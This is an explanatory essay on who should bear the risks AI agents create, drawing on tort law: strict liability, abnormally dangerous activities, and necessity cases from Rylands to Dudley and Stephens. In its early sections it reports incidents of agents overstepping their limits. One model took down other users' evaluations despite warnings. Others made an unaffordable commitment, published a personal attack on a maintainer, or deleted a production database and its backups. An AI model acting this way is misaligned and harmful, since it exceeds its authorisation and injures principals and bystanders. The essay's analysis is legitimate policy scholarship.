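# Who should bear the risks that AI agents create, those they serve or bystanders?

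## What does it mean for an AI agent to shift a risk to a bystander?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by taking actions such as moving files, sending messages, buying things and changing settings on machines. Most tasks can be done in more than one way, and the methods differ in what they cost, how long they take and who gets hurt if something goes wrong. An agent shifts a risk to a bystander when it picks a method that is cheap or safe for whoever it serves because someone else bears the danger. People have long shifted risks to their neighbours, and tort law has rules about it. Some of those rules make the creator of a danger pay for the harm even when nobody was careless. The open question is whether these rules should also guide the choices that AI agents make.

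Suppose a small firm keeps its records on a server it shares with other customers, including a dental clinic that keeps its appointment book there. The firm asks an AI agent to move the records to a new database before Monday. The agent can copy everything at once overnight. This costs almost nothing and usually nobody notices, but it may overload the server and cut off the other customers for part of the next day. Or the agent can rent a separate machine and work there from a backup, which takes longer and costs the firm more but can't disrupt anyone else if it goes wrong. The firm hasn't mentioned the other customers, and the clinic doesn't know about the move.

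If the agent counts only what the firm will pay, the overnight burst is clearly the better option. The firm avoids a definite expense, and the clinic instead bears the risk of being closed for a morning.

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported an incident close to this. A researcher had asked an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation running on a server. The model did so in a way that also took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic was fairly confident that in this and similar incidents the model was trying to finish its assigned task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. It found that the final version was greatly improved but still had some of this tendency.

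### Agents, principals and bystanders

Computer scientists and lawyers use the word "agent" differently. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, define an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective function (a formal statement of what counts as success) to change its environment. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything, so this legal relation does not strictly exist between a firm and its AI agent. "Principal" is still the most convenient word for the person or organisation an AI agent acts for. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give the examples of a traveller whose agent books a trip and a radiologist whose agent drafts a first reading of a scan. An AI agent also has a developer,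 who trained the underlying model, and a deployer, who put the agent into service. Sometimes one company fills all three roles.

A bystander is someone who may be harmed by an activity without taking part in it or agreeing to its risks. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells two incidents from early 2026 that show the difference between harm to a bystander and harm to the principal, the person the agent serves. In the first, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which he could not pay. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend, so the loss fell on the principal. In the second, a software maintainer turned down code that an autonomous agent had submitted, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer, which its operator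 had not reviewed. The maintainer was a bystander who had never asked the agent for anything.

It is often less clear who counts as a bystander. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the company's customers lost their reservations and records. They had chosen to deal with PocketOS, but presumably not with an agent that could erase its backups, so it seems right to treat them as bystanders, although they have a contract to rely on. The Anthropic incident is harder because who counts as a bystander depends on how broadly one defines the principal. The other users were bystanders if the principal was the researcher, but if it was the whole company and they worked for it, the company damaged itself.

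Agency law requires a human agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. Taken alone, this duty of loyalty favours the overnight burst. But a principal cannot authorise an agent to break the law, and a human agent who injures an outsider can face financial and even criminal penalties. A human technician therefore has a personal reason to consider the clinic. Riedl and Desai point out that software agents face no such penalties, and that computer science has too little theory about the outsiders agents deal with. A software agent therefore has no equivalent reason to consider the clinic unless someone builds one in.

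### Risk and externality

In ordinary speech, a risk is a bad thing that may happen, or the chance of it. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, professional risk analysts usually mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be, and they generally take that probability to be an objective frequency or propensity. An agent on a shared server can only estimate the probability, but it can still use the product, often called expected harm, to compare a likely short outage with an unlikely long one.

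Expected harm, which is likelihood times severity, does not depend on who is harmed. A morning's closure at the clinic counts the same as one at the firm if the two are equally bad and equally likely. An agent that ignores the clinic multiplies correctly but leaves the clinic's expected harm out of the total.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside it and isn't reflected in its price. A beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbor's orchard creates a positive externality. Many externalities are tiny, but Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts large ones among the main reasons governments intervene in an economy. Internalizing a harm means making the decision-maker count it as a cost. A tax, the threat of a lawsuit, or decency can do that.

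### Counting the harm, paying for it, suffering it

Saying that someone should "bear the risk" of an activity can mean any of three things. It can mean that whoever chooses should take the harm into account, by giving weight to the clinic's possible closed morning when comparing methods. It can mean that someone should pay for the harm once it has happened. Or it can mean that someone should suffer the harm, as do the clinic's receptionist and the patient with a toothache who finds that nobody has a record of the appointment.

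Whether a harm is counted, who pays for it and who suffers it are separate questions. A firm with generous insurance may see its victims paid without ever having counted the harm to them. An agent may count the clinic's harm in full, go ahead because the saving is larger, and leave the clinic with no compensation for the outage. A later payment can shift a financial loss from the clinic to the firm more or less completely, but it can't shift pain or injury. If an agent steers a vehicle instead of managing a database, the person the vehicle hits suffers the injury, whoever pays for it afterwards.

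An AI agent can take a risk into account, but it can't bear the loss itself, because it owns nothing to pay with and has no body to injure. If it rents the separate machine, it spends the firm's money. So requiring an agent to internalize a risk in practice means requiring a person or company behind it to bear the result, usually the principal. But a deployer that sells data migration at a fixed price would absorb the extra cost itself, and a developer that trained its model always to prefer the separate machine would be spending every customer's money, probably without asking any of them.

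Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that AI programs are technologies that some people use with effects on other people, and that these people are always the real parties in interest. They therefore conclude that the law should make companies bear the costs of the risks they impose, including the risks of deciding to use AI in the first place. Replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

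*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on identifying agents for legal purposes, argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable, alongside their principals or instead of them.

The paper imagines a legal system in which Wal-Mart could be held liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not, and warns that an economy full of AI agents will look like that if only principals can be liable. The argument depends on agents having stable goals and pursuing them in ways their principals cannot predict. Even if such agents exist, they can pay only out of assets that someone has given them or allowed them to earn. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also notes that AI systems are not currently legal persons.

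### Torts, negligence and strict liability

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes harm of a legally recognised kind to persons or property. The injured person brings the case, rather than the state as in criminal law. They need no earlier agreement with the person who did the harm, so tort law fits the situation of the clinic, which has no contract with the firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* says the field answers two questions: how people may treat each other, and "whose problem it is when things go wrong".

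Most tort cases concern negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused, in a sufficiently direct way, an injury the law recognises. The standard of care is objective, so it does not depend on the defendant's intentions. In the leading case, a farmer who had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his best. Ayres and Balkin think such standards fit AI agents well, because a court can apply them without asking what the software intended.

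Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show carelessness. A company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. The same rule applies to dangerous activities, and the textbook example is a builder who blasts rock. If the overnight burst was a sensible method that went wrong through bad luck, the clinic would bear its own loss under negligence, but under strict liability the firm would pay because its activity caused the harm.

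The usual payment is compensatory damages, a sum meant to put the injured person back where they were before. Courts occasionally add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and sometimes issue an injunction, an order to stop. An employer is generally liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, which is one reason lawyers consider whether the principal is liable when an AI agent does damage.

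But even if the firm was careless, the clinic might well get nothing. Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for pure economic loss, meaning income lost when the defendant has neither injured anyone nor damaged the plaintiff's property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the continued availability of things one relies on among the interests that the common law of torts declines to protect. The clinic may have a contract claim against the company that runs the server, but that claim would not be against the firm. An agent that counted only the harms its principal would have to pay for could therefore give the outage no weight. Anyone who wants the agent to spare the clinic must want it to count harms for which its principal is not legally liable.

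### Choosing beforehand and paying afterwards

Much legal writing on AI agents is about who should be liable after an agent has done harm. Yao, for instance, proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised, and assign liability accordingly. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

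How the agent should choose is a separate question. Kolt and colleagues distinguish regulating those who build and deploy AI from legal alignment, which means designing AI systems that themselves follow legal rules and principles. In one of their examples, an AI system that markets a product refrains from fraudulent claims whether or not fraud law applies to it. Similarly, an agent could choose as a person under strict liability would have reason to choose, even though no court could make the agent pay damages.

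An agent decides whether to put bystanders at risk each time it acts, but a court can step in only after an accident, and only if the victim knows whom to sue. A clinic whose screens go blank may never learn why. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured agent that watches prices by sending millions of queries an hour to an outside service, which slows the service down for everyone else. The provider can see the traffic but cannot tell whose it is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined. Those third parties were rarely notified or given a way to challenge what the agent had done. Liability does little for them, but an agent that had considered the harm to them beforehand might have avoided it.

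Still, strict liability cannot be applied unchanged to the agent's choice, because it is a rule about compensation. It allows the firm to use the cheap method, the overnight burst, as long as the firm pays for any harm the law recognises. If the agent only weighs the clinic's loss as if the firm had to cover it, and the firm does not actually have to pay, the agent will still choose the burst whenever the saving is larger than the expected harm. If the server then fails, the clinic bears the loss while the firm keeps the saving.

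## When does tort law make someone pay for harm done without fault?

Someone who takes reasonable care and still injures a stranger usually owes nothing. The best-known exception comes from an English case about a flooded coal mine. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks had a reservoir built to supply their mill. Their engineer and contractor noticed the filled-in shafts of an abandoned mine beneath the site but did not deal with them properly. As the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts, ran along the old workings and flooded the mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. The mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness in it.

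In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made the defendants pay even though they were not at fault. It approved a rule, stated by Mr Justice Blackburn in the court below, that anyone who, for his own purposes, collects on his land something likely to do harm if it gets out "must keep it in at his peril". Blackburn allowed an excuse if the escape was the victim's own fault, and perhaps if it was an act of God, but not merely because the owner had taken care.

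Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, tied the rule to a "non-natural" use of land, which roughly means bringing in something that was not there before. The judges illustrated this with two earlier disputes between mine owners. In one, water seeped into the lower mine after the owner of the upper mine had dug out all his coal, and the lower owner had no claim. In the other, the upper owner pumped up extra water to work his own mine, and it ran into his neighbour's. He had to pay, although he had not been careless, because he had added to the danger for his own benefit. English courts have since narrowed the meaning of non-natural use. In a teaching podcast, Oxford University Press defines it as a special use that brings increased danger to others, as opposed to an ordinary use of the land.

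### The American tests

In the United States, the doctrine now goes by the name of abnormally dangerous activities. Its usual statement comes from the Restatements, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes in numbered sections. They are not statutes, but state courts often adopt them. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, a collection for law students, reprints the main sections. Under section 519 of the Second Restatement (1977), a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it does to people, land or belongings even after taking the utmost care. Section 520 gives a court six factors to consider:

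- (a) whether there is a high risk of some harm to others;
- (b) whether the harm is likely to be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care fails to eliminate the risk;
- (d) how far the activity is out of the ordinary;
- (e) whether it is in the wrong place;
- (f) whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A New York case from 1822 illustrates all six. A balloonist accidentally landed in a city vegetable garden, and the crowd that rushed to help him trampled the crop. He had to pay for the damage even though he had flown as carefully as anyone then could. Nobody knew how to land a balloon at a chosen spot, so he was likely to land somewhere unwanted, and the landing could have killed people in the crowd. Few people flew balloons, a packed city was a bad place to fly one when open country was nearby, and the community gained little from the flight.

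The Third Restatement (2010) replaced the six factors with two requirements. Under section 20, the activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Courts no longer balance factors, because an activity must meet both requirements. Location is no longer a separate factor, though it presumably still affects the size of the risk. In the most controversial change, the drafters expressly rejected the idea that an activity's value to the community should count directly against strict liability, so a useful activity can still be abnormally dangerous (Simons 2009, *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*).

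### The leaking tank car

Most American law students learn the doctrine from a chemical spill. In January 1979 the manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana and sent it towards New Jersey. The car started leaking just south of Chicago, in a yard owned by the Indiana Harbor Belt, a small switching railway. Up to 4,000 gallons escaped, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours. The clean-up cost the railway $981,022.75, and it sued Cyanamid for the money.

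The railway won at first in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), before Judge Moran of the federal district court in Illinois. He gave the most weight to location, because a spill beside thousands of homes does far more damage than the same spill in empty country. He also found the activity uncommon, because very few people ship acrylonitrile by the tank car, however often they do it. Care could make a spill unlikely but could not rule it out, since a hidden defect or freak weather can derail any train.

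Cyanamid appealed, and in 1990 Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision. He started from factor (c). In his view, negligence is the normal rule, and it works well when people can avoid accidents by being careful. Strict liability is for dangers that care cannot remove, where people can prevent accidents only by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. Care could have prevented this leak. Acrylonitrile doesn't corrode valves, and workers who opened the car's valve box had found the valve open, with nuts and bolts loose or missing, so somebody had been careless, whether Cyanamid, the leasing company or one of the railways. Posner thought the danger from a well-maintained car was negligible.

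Posner also noted that acrylonitrile ranked only fifty-third in a table of 125 hazardous materials that railways carry in bulk, so strict liability here would extend to the shippers of at least 52 others. Routing them all away from cities was hardly possible, because the railway hubs are in cities, and a longer route on worse track may cause more accidents than it prevents. Posner also thought the railway was suing the wrong party. He wrote that the law classes activities, not substances, as abnormally dangerous. The relevant activity was moving the chemical by rail through populated areas, and a manufacturer does not engage in it merely because its product becomes dangerous in other hands. Cyanamid had done more than most shippers by leasing and loading the car, but the railway had not based its argument on that. Cyanamid therefore won on strict liability, though the railway could go back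 and try to prove negligence.

The two judges disagreed mainly about how much danger must remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. If any remaining risk is enough, as Moran's reasoning suggests, nearly every industrial activity qualifies. Posner's reading seems better, and it fits the Third Restatement's phrase "highly significant risk". But his reading also lets a court dismiss almost any danger by supposing that someone could have been more careful. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) argues that Posner's opinion led courts to avoid strict liability even for businesses that put outsiders at high risk.

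Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, thinks the result was sensible but would have reached it for a different reason. The railway that sued Cyanamid was part of the same contractual chain, collected a fee for the use of its tracks, and arguably accepted the risk. The families who had to leave their homes were true bystanders, but they were not the plaintiffs.

### Blasting and driving

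The largest group of successful claims concerns explosives. In November 1962 contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn and wrecked it. The owner, Ann Spano, did not try to prove carelessness. Under a New York rule from 1893 she would have lost, because the blast had thrown no rocks onto her property. In 1969 the state's highest court abandoned that rule. Chief Judge Fuld wrote that the question was whether the contractors or an innocent neighbour should bear the cost of the damage, not whether the blasting should stop.

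Driving surely injures far more people than blasting, yet an injured person generally has to prove that the driver was careless. Posner's explanation was that people probably don't see a very common activity as especially hazardous, or else have ways of making it safe. The Third Restatement's comments, which Simons quotes, add as a point about fairness that drivers impose roughly similar risks on each other and that the benefits of driving are spread widely. A blaster, by contrast, endangers neighbours who do no blasting, and does so for its own profit.

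This explanation doesn't fit every case. A pedestrian who never drives imposes no comparable risk on motorists. Simons points out that blasting benefits many people by making construction cheaper, while a neighbour gets nothing from someone else's dog. About half of American jurisdictions impose strict liability by statute for bites from dogs with no history of biting. For other animals, a claim can still fail because the animal is common. In 2015 a Washington court heard the case of an 82-year-old farmer whose friend's ram had battered him for up to half an hour. The ram had seemed friendly and the farmer refused to accuse his friend of negligence, so he could win only under strict liability. He lost, partly because dangerous stud animals are a normal part of farming.

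The economist Steven Shavell (2024) calls it a serious policy mistake to limit strict liability to uncommon activities, because this shields every common activity however much harm it does. Shavell (2018) found no other country that limits strict liability in this way. His objection rests on the economic case for making people pay for the risks they create. If he is right, commonness is a poor guide to which risks an AI agent should count against its principal.

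### Which harms count, and which victims

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous. Moran noted that if Cyanamid's tank car had come loose and run over a worker, the chemical inside would have been irrelevant, because any railway car can do that. In an older example that Simons retells, the keeper of a tame bear is liable without fault if it bites someone, but not if a careful driver runs into it after it has escaped and fallen asleep on a dark road.

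Under section 522 of the Second Restatement of Torts, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, even if an animal, a storm or another person's recklessness unexpectedly causes that harm. This may not apply when someone else causes the harm deliberately, which could matter if a hacker takes over an AI agent.

What the victim did also matters. Historically, a victim's ordinary carelessness did not affect a strict liability claim, but knowingly accepting the danger defeated it. The Third Restatement instead lets a court compare the parties' responsibility and reduce the damages. It also excludes from strict liability claims people who came close to the danger to benefit from it. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and mauls someone who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but a visitor mauled inside the zoo must prove negligence.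 An airline passenger must also prove negligence, while a person on the ground need not. According to a note to the Illinois Courts' model jury instructions, the Second Restatement gives no strict liability claim to people who trespass intentionally or negligently.

### Two tasks for an AI agent

An agent could treat the six factors as questions to answer before it acts. Suppose a shop tells its agent to email a sale notice to 40,000 customers. Suppose also that the manager of a chemical plant across the road from houses tells an agent to raise a running reactor's output by changing its temperature and pressure settings.

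| Question | Bulk email | Live plant settings |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Is there a high risk of harm to others? | No | Depends on the reaction and the size of the change |
| (b) Would the harm be great? | No, mostly annoyance | Yes, a fire or a toxic cloud |
| (c) Does danger remain after reasonable care? | Very little | Unclear |
| (d) Is the activity uncommon? | No | Probably |
| (e) Is it in the wrong place? | Hardly applies | Probably, because of the houses |
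| (f) Do the dangers outweigh the value? | No | Depends on the plant |

The email fails both of the Third Restatement's requirements, since it carries no significant risk of physical harm and businesses send such messages all the time. The agent might still expose the whole customer list, or a pharmacy's agent might tell patients the wrong dose. But checking the message and trying it on a few addresses first would prevent most of these mistakes, so they are cases for negligence or privacy law. This form of strict liability would not help the dental clinic either, since losing access to an appointment book isn't physical harm.

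An accident at the plant could clearly be severe, and the plant has neighbours. The hard question is (c), whether reasonable care would control the risk. Reasonable care might mean trying the new settings in a simulation, changing them in small steps, getting an engineer's approval and keeping an automatic shut-off that the agent cannot override. Posner's reasoning supports negligence if those precautions make a disaster very unlikely, and strict liability if the reaction can run out of control anyway. Only someone who knows the chemistry can tell which is the case, and it is a separate question whether software can find out.

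The answer to (c) also depends on whether one describes the activity as running a chemical plant, changing the settings of a live reactor, or letting an AI agent change them. In the tank car case, Moran refused to describe the activity as shipping acrylonitrile in a defective car, because the test under Illinois law is how dangerous an activity is in its normal state. A court following him should not count a faulty agent as part of the activity either. But if agents of this type occasionally do something unexpected even when they work as well as anyone can make them, their unpredictability is part of the normal state, and the case for strict liability is stronger. The description also affects (d), because running a chemical plant may be uncommon while letting software adjust industrial equipment is not.

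If the reactor exploded and the activity qualified, the families across the road would have a strict liability claim against the plant's operator. An outside contractor working there for pay might not have one, since the Third Restatement treats a vet who accepts a dangerous dog for a fee as someone who benefits from the danger. The rule also would not cover accidents unrelated to the chemicals, such as one of the agent's changes closing a loading gate on a delivery driver.

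### Is advanced AI itself abnormally dangerous?

Several writers want strict liability to apply to AI development as a whole. For now, according to an article on the legal website Lawfare, AI developers can expect negligence to be the usual standard, with strict liability in certain cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares building frontier AI, the most capable models, to blasting and keeping a pet tiger. An article in Tech Policy Press also compares advanced AI to blasting, and to handling nuclear waste, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes strict liability for systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, with exemptions for weak or passive ones. An agent that carries out long tasks alone is not passive, so it would be exempt mainly if it were weak.

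The most detailed version is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be liable without proof of fault for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or property damage above a billion dollars. They could not argue in defence that the model had acted autonomously, and contracts that pass the liability on to customers would be void. The bill would exempt deployers and users unless they are frontier developers or under common control with one, though other law would still apply to them. So the bill treats the developer as the creator of the risk, whoever the agent was working for. It would not cover an explosion that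 killed ten of the plant's neighbours, unless the damage qualified in some other way.

Courts would find it hard to extend existing doctrine that far without legislation. A developer resembles the manufacturer in Posner's opinion, whose product becomes dangerous after it leaves the factory. vLex's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a federal court in Nebraska that followed Posner in a case about hydrogen sulfide and held that section 519 covers only activities, not products. The model bill avoids this obstacle by naming development and release as the dangerous activity. This also helps show that the activity is not in common usage, because only a few companies train frontier models, while many people use them. A claim against someone who merely runs an office agent would weaken as such agents became more common.

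The bill's findings state that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, which is what the doctrine requires. But the group's accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), also argues that the public cannot trust the largest AI companies to take reasonable care. That may well be true, but negligence law already covers carelessness, so the better argument for liability without fault is that nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe.

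*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) objects that labelling AI abnormally dangerous might achieve little because, in contrast with dynamite, it may be impossible to find and correct the defect in an AI system. This is a real difficulty for product liability claims that require proof of a defective design, but it is a weak objection to strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which requires no defect. A developer that cannot fix its model can still release it later, or to fewer people, or not at all, and Posner wanted strict liability to influence those choices.

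The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan raises a more serious objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives a qualified defence of negligence. General-purpose models benefit many people who never pay the developer. Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders but gives it no credit for those benefits, so it may discourage useful work. Under negligence, a court can consider both the harm and the benefits when it decides what was reasonable. In effect, Ramakrishnan wants the value of the activity to matter again, after the Third Restatement removed it as a factor.

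Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. But the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' dangers, and Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation before harm occurs.

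Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks existing doctrines are flexible enough for AI, including employers' liability for their employees, which also makes someone pay without being at fault. In a case from the 1960s, a drunken American sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock. The dock flooded and the ship slid off its blocks. The United States, as his employer, had to pay for the damage to the dock, because damage by returning crew was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there. The government would have owed nothing if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

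Lior argues that AI agents never act for purposes of their own, because they exist only to carry out their tasks, and so their principals should always be liable. Lior defines the principal as whoever can best control the agent, which may be the developer early on and the operator later. The claim that agents never act for their own purposes is hard to reconcile with the agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer. Its operator might still have to pay under the reasoning in the dry dock case, if attacks like that are a characteristic risk of deploying such an agent.

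## What does the law say when a person in danger pushes the danger onto someone else?

Unlike anyone in the tank car case, an agent that shifts a risk chooses who might suffer from it. The closest legal cases involve people already in danger, from a storm, a robber or starvation, who escaped by making someone else bear the harm or the risk.

### Ships and docks

In November 1904 Sylvester Ploof was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm came up. He tied the boat to a private dock on Henry Putnam's island, but Putnam's caretaker untied it. Ploof claimed that the storm then drove the sloop ashore, destroyed it and threw the family into the water, injuring them.

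Putnam argued that Ploof had no legal case even if all this was true. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908), the Supreme Court of Vermont disagreed. Tying up at a stranger's dock is normally a trespass, but necessity can justify it, especially when lives are at stake. The court compared Ploof to a traveller who crosses a field because the road is blocked, and to someone who runs across another person's land to escape an attacker. If Ploof needed the dock, the caretaker had no right to untie his boat, and Putnam was legally responsible for what the caretaker did.

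Vogel (2001), in *Cases in Context*, reports that Ploof won $650 at the trial in 1909. She adds that the caretaker knew the family, that they lived on their boat, and that the owners of lakeside holiday homes accused them of stealing. None of this appears in the court's opinion.

Under the rule lawyers call private necessity, a person may use or damage someone else's property to prevent a more serious harm. *Ploof* did not settle who pays if the boat damages the dock, but another court faced that question two years later.

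The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth in November 1905 when the wind reached fifty miles an hour. No tug would tow it away. The crew kept it tied up through the night, replacing lines as they broke or wore through, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, doing $500 of damage to the dock.

In *Vincent v Lake Erie* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had shown good judgment in keeping their ship at the dock during a storm, and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately holding it where it would damage the dock. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, or if the lines had broken without anyone's carelessness and the ship had drifted into another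 boat. The court also imagined that the crew had moored the ship with a valuable cable they found on the dock. Nobody would doubt that the cable's owner could recover its price, however good the crew's reasons for taking it.

Two judges dissented. They thought the damage was an unavoidable accident, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts to berth ships there accepts the risk of storms. They also didn't see why replacing the cables should matter, since, as they read the majority opinion, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the crew had used strong cables from the start. Their contract argument is stronger, because a dock owner can charge for storm damage in advance. But it doesn't help much with bystanders, who have no chance to charge for the risk.

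In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher grouped this case with the flooded mine in *Rylands*. He argued that in both cases the defendant exposed the victim to a risk of a different order from any the victim imposed in return. A ship in a storm threatens a dock far more than the dock threatens the ship. If two ships had tied up to one buoy, each would have endangered the other, and Fletcher would have each owner bear their own losses.

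The master of the *Reynolds* was an agent in the ordinary legal sense. He served the shipowner well by using someone else's dock, and the shipowner paid for the damage. His case is a fairly good model for an AI agent. Suppose a disk starts to fail while the agent is moving the firm's records, and the agent can save them only by overwriting the dental clinic's old backups. If the records are worth far more than the backups and there is no time to ask, *Vincent* suggests that the agent may overwrite them and that the firm must then compensate the clinic for its loss. A court might not treat backups as it treats a dock, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

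A person who pushes a danger onto someone else does not always have to pay, though. The Vermont court retold an old English case in which a storm threatened to sink a ferry from Gravesend to London, and one passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the load. He owed nothing, because the storm had endangered everyone on board, including the casket's owner, and each passenger had to bear his own loss. But if the ferryman had created the danger by overloading the ferry, the owner could have claimed against him, even though a passenger had chosen whose property to sacrifice.

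### The abandoned cab

Shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, an armed robber got into a taxi in Manhattan and ordered the driver to drive off. The robber's victim and a crowd were chasing them. After about fifteen feet, the driver braked hard to throw the robber off balance and jumped out. The cab kept moving, mounted the sidewalk and hit a mother and her two small children, who were only slightly hurt. They sued the cab company for negligence.

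Krauss's *Freedom from Control, Freedom from Choice?* quotes the opinion in *Cordas v Peerless* (1941). The injured family's lawyer argued that the public's interest in being safe from a moving car with no driver outweighs the driver's right to jump out, even to save his life. Justice Carlin replied that some people do face down lions, but the law does not require ordinary people to do the same. Quoting an earlier case, he called self-preservation "the first law of nature". The court awarded the family no damages because the driver had not been negligent.

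This result looks strange beside *Vincent*, because the owner of a damaged dock collected $500 while a mother whose children were hit by a runaway cab collected nothing. One difference is that the ship's crew had all night and knew exactly what they were damaging, while the driver had a few seconds and did not aim the cab at anyone. Krauss points out that the family sued only for negligence, not for battery, which would require a deliberate injury. A negligence claim fails if the driver acted as a reasonable person might have with a gun pointed at him.

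In such situations, courts in many American states apply the sudden-emergency doctrine. The New York Court of Appeals gave a standard definition in *Lifson v City of Syracuse* (2011). The doctrine applies to someone who faces a sudden and unexpected event that leaves little or no time for thought, or that reasonably disturbs them so much that they have to act without weighing the alternatives. That person may avoid a finding of negligence if they acted reasonably in the emergency and did not create it. *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida* shows that the doctrine rests on two different ideas: that excitement upsets people's judgment, and that they have no time to think.

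The doctrine does not cover events that the person should have expected. In *Lifson*, a driver turned west at about four o'clock on a February afternoon, was blinded by the sun and killed a pedestrian. The court held that the driver should have expected the sun to be low in the west. It had earlier ruled the same way on a driver who slid on an icy hill after two hours of bad weather, but it had allowed the doctrine for a driver when a child ran out between parked cars. A few states have abolished the doctrine, now that juries can divide the blame between the parties instead of having to choose one.

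Fletcher thinks the driver in *Cordas* was excused rather than justified. A justified act is right, or at least permissible, and other people may do the same in future. If an act is only excused, it was still wrong, but the person can't fairly be blamed because of the pressure they were under. Fletcher thinks the driver's jump endangered more people than it saved, so it couldn't be justified, but the threat of the gun excused it. Carlin, however, calls the driver's conduct reasonable, which sounds more like a justification. Fletcher complains that the reasonable-person test has blurred the two ideas, and the difference between them matters a great deal for a machine.

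### Killing an innocent person to survive

Criminal law is much stricter about deliberate killing. In July 1884 Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift in an open boat with two other members of a yacht's crew. They killed the youngest, Richard Parker, and ate him. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, the weakest, would probably have died before them.

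The court still found them guilty of murder in the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. Lord Coleridge, the Chief Justice, held that necessity allows a private person to kill in self-defence, and that this means killing an attacker. He relied on the jurist Lord Hale, who had discussed a man who can escape a murderous assailant only by killing some innocent person nearby to satisfy him. Hale thought that the man ought to die himself. He may kill the assailant, but he may not pass the danger on to somebody who has done nothing. (Whether a person who creates a danger without meaning any harm is more like the assailant or the innocent is a question about moral liability to harm, which the court had no need to answer.)

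Coleridge also asked who would decide whether the killing was necessary. If the law accepted the defence, the person who stood to gain would decide, and these two men had chosen the youngest and weakest as their victim. Mr Justice Grove, another of the judges, added that the same argument would let the survivors go on killing one another until only one was left. The court did not excuse the men either, although the judges admitted that the men's suffering was terrible and that they themselves might not have resisted the temptation. The court sentenced the men to death and left mercy to the Crown, which reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

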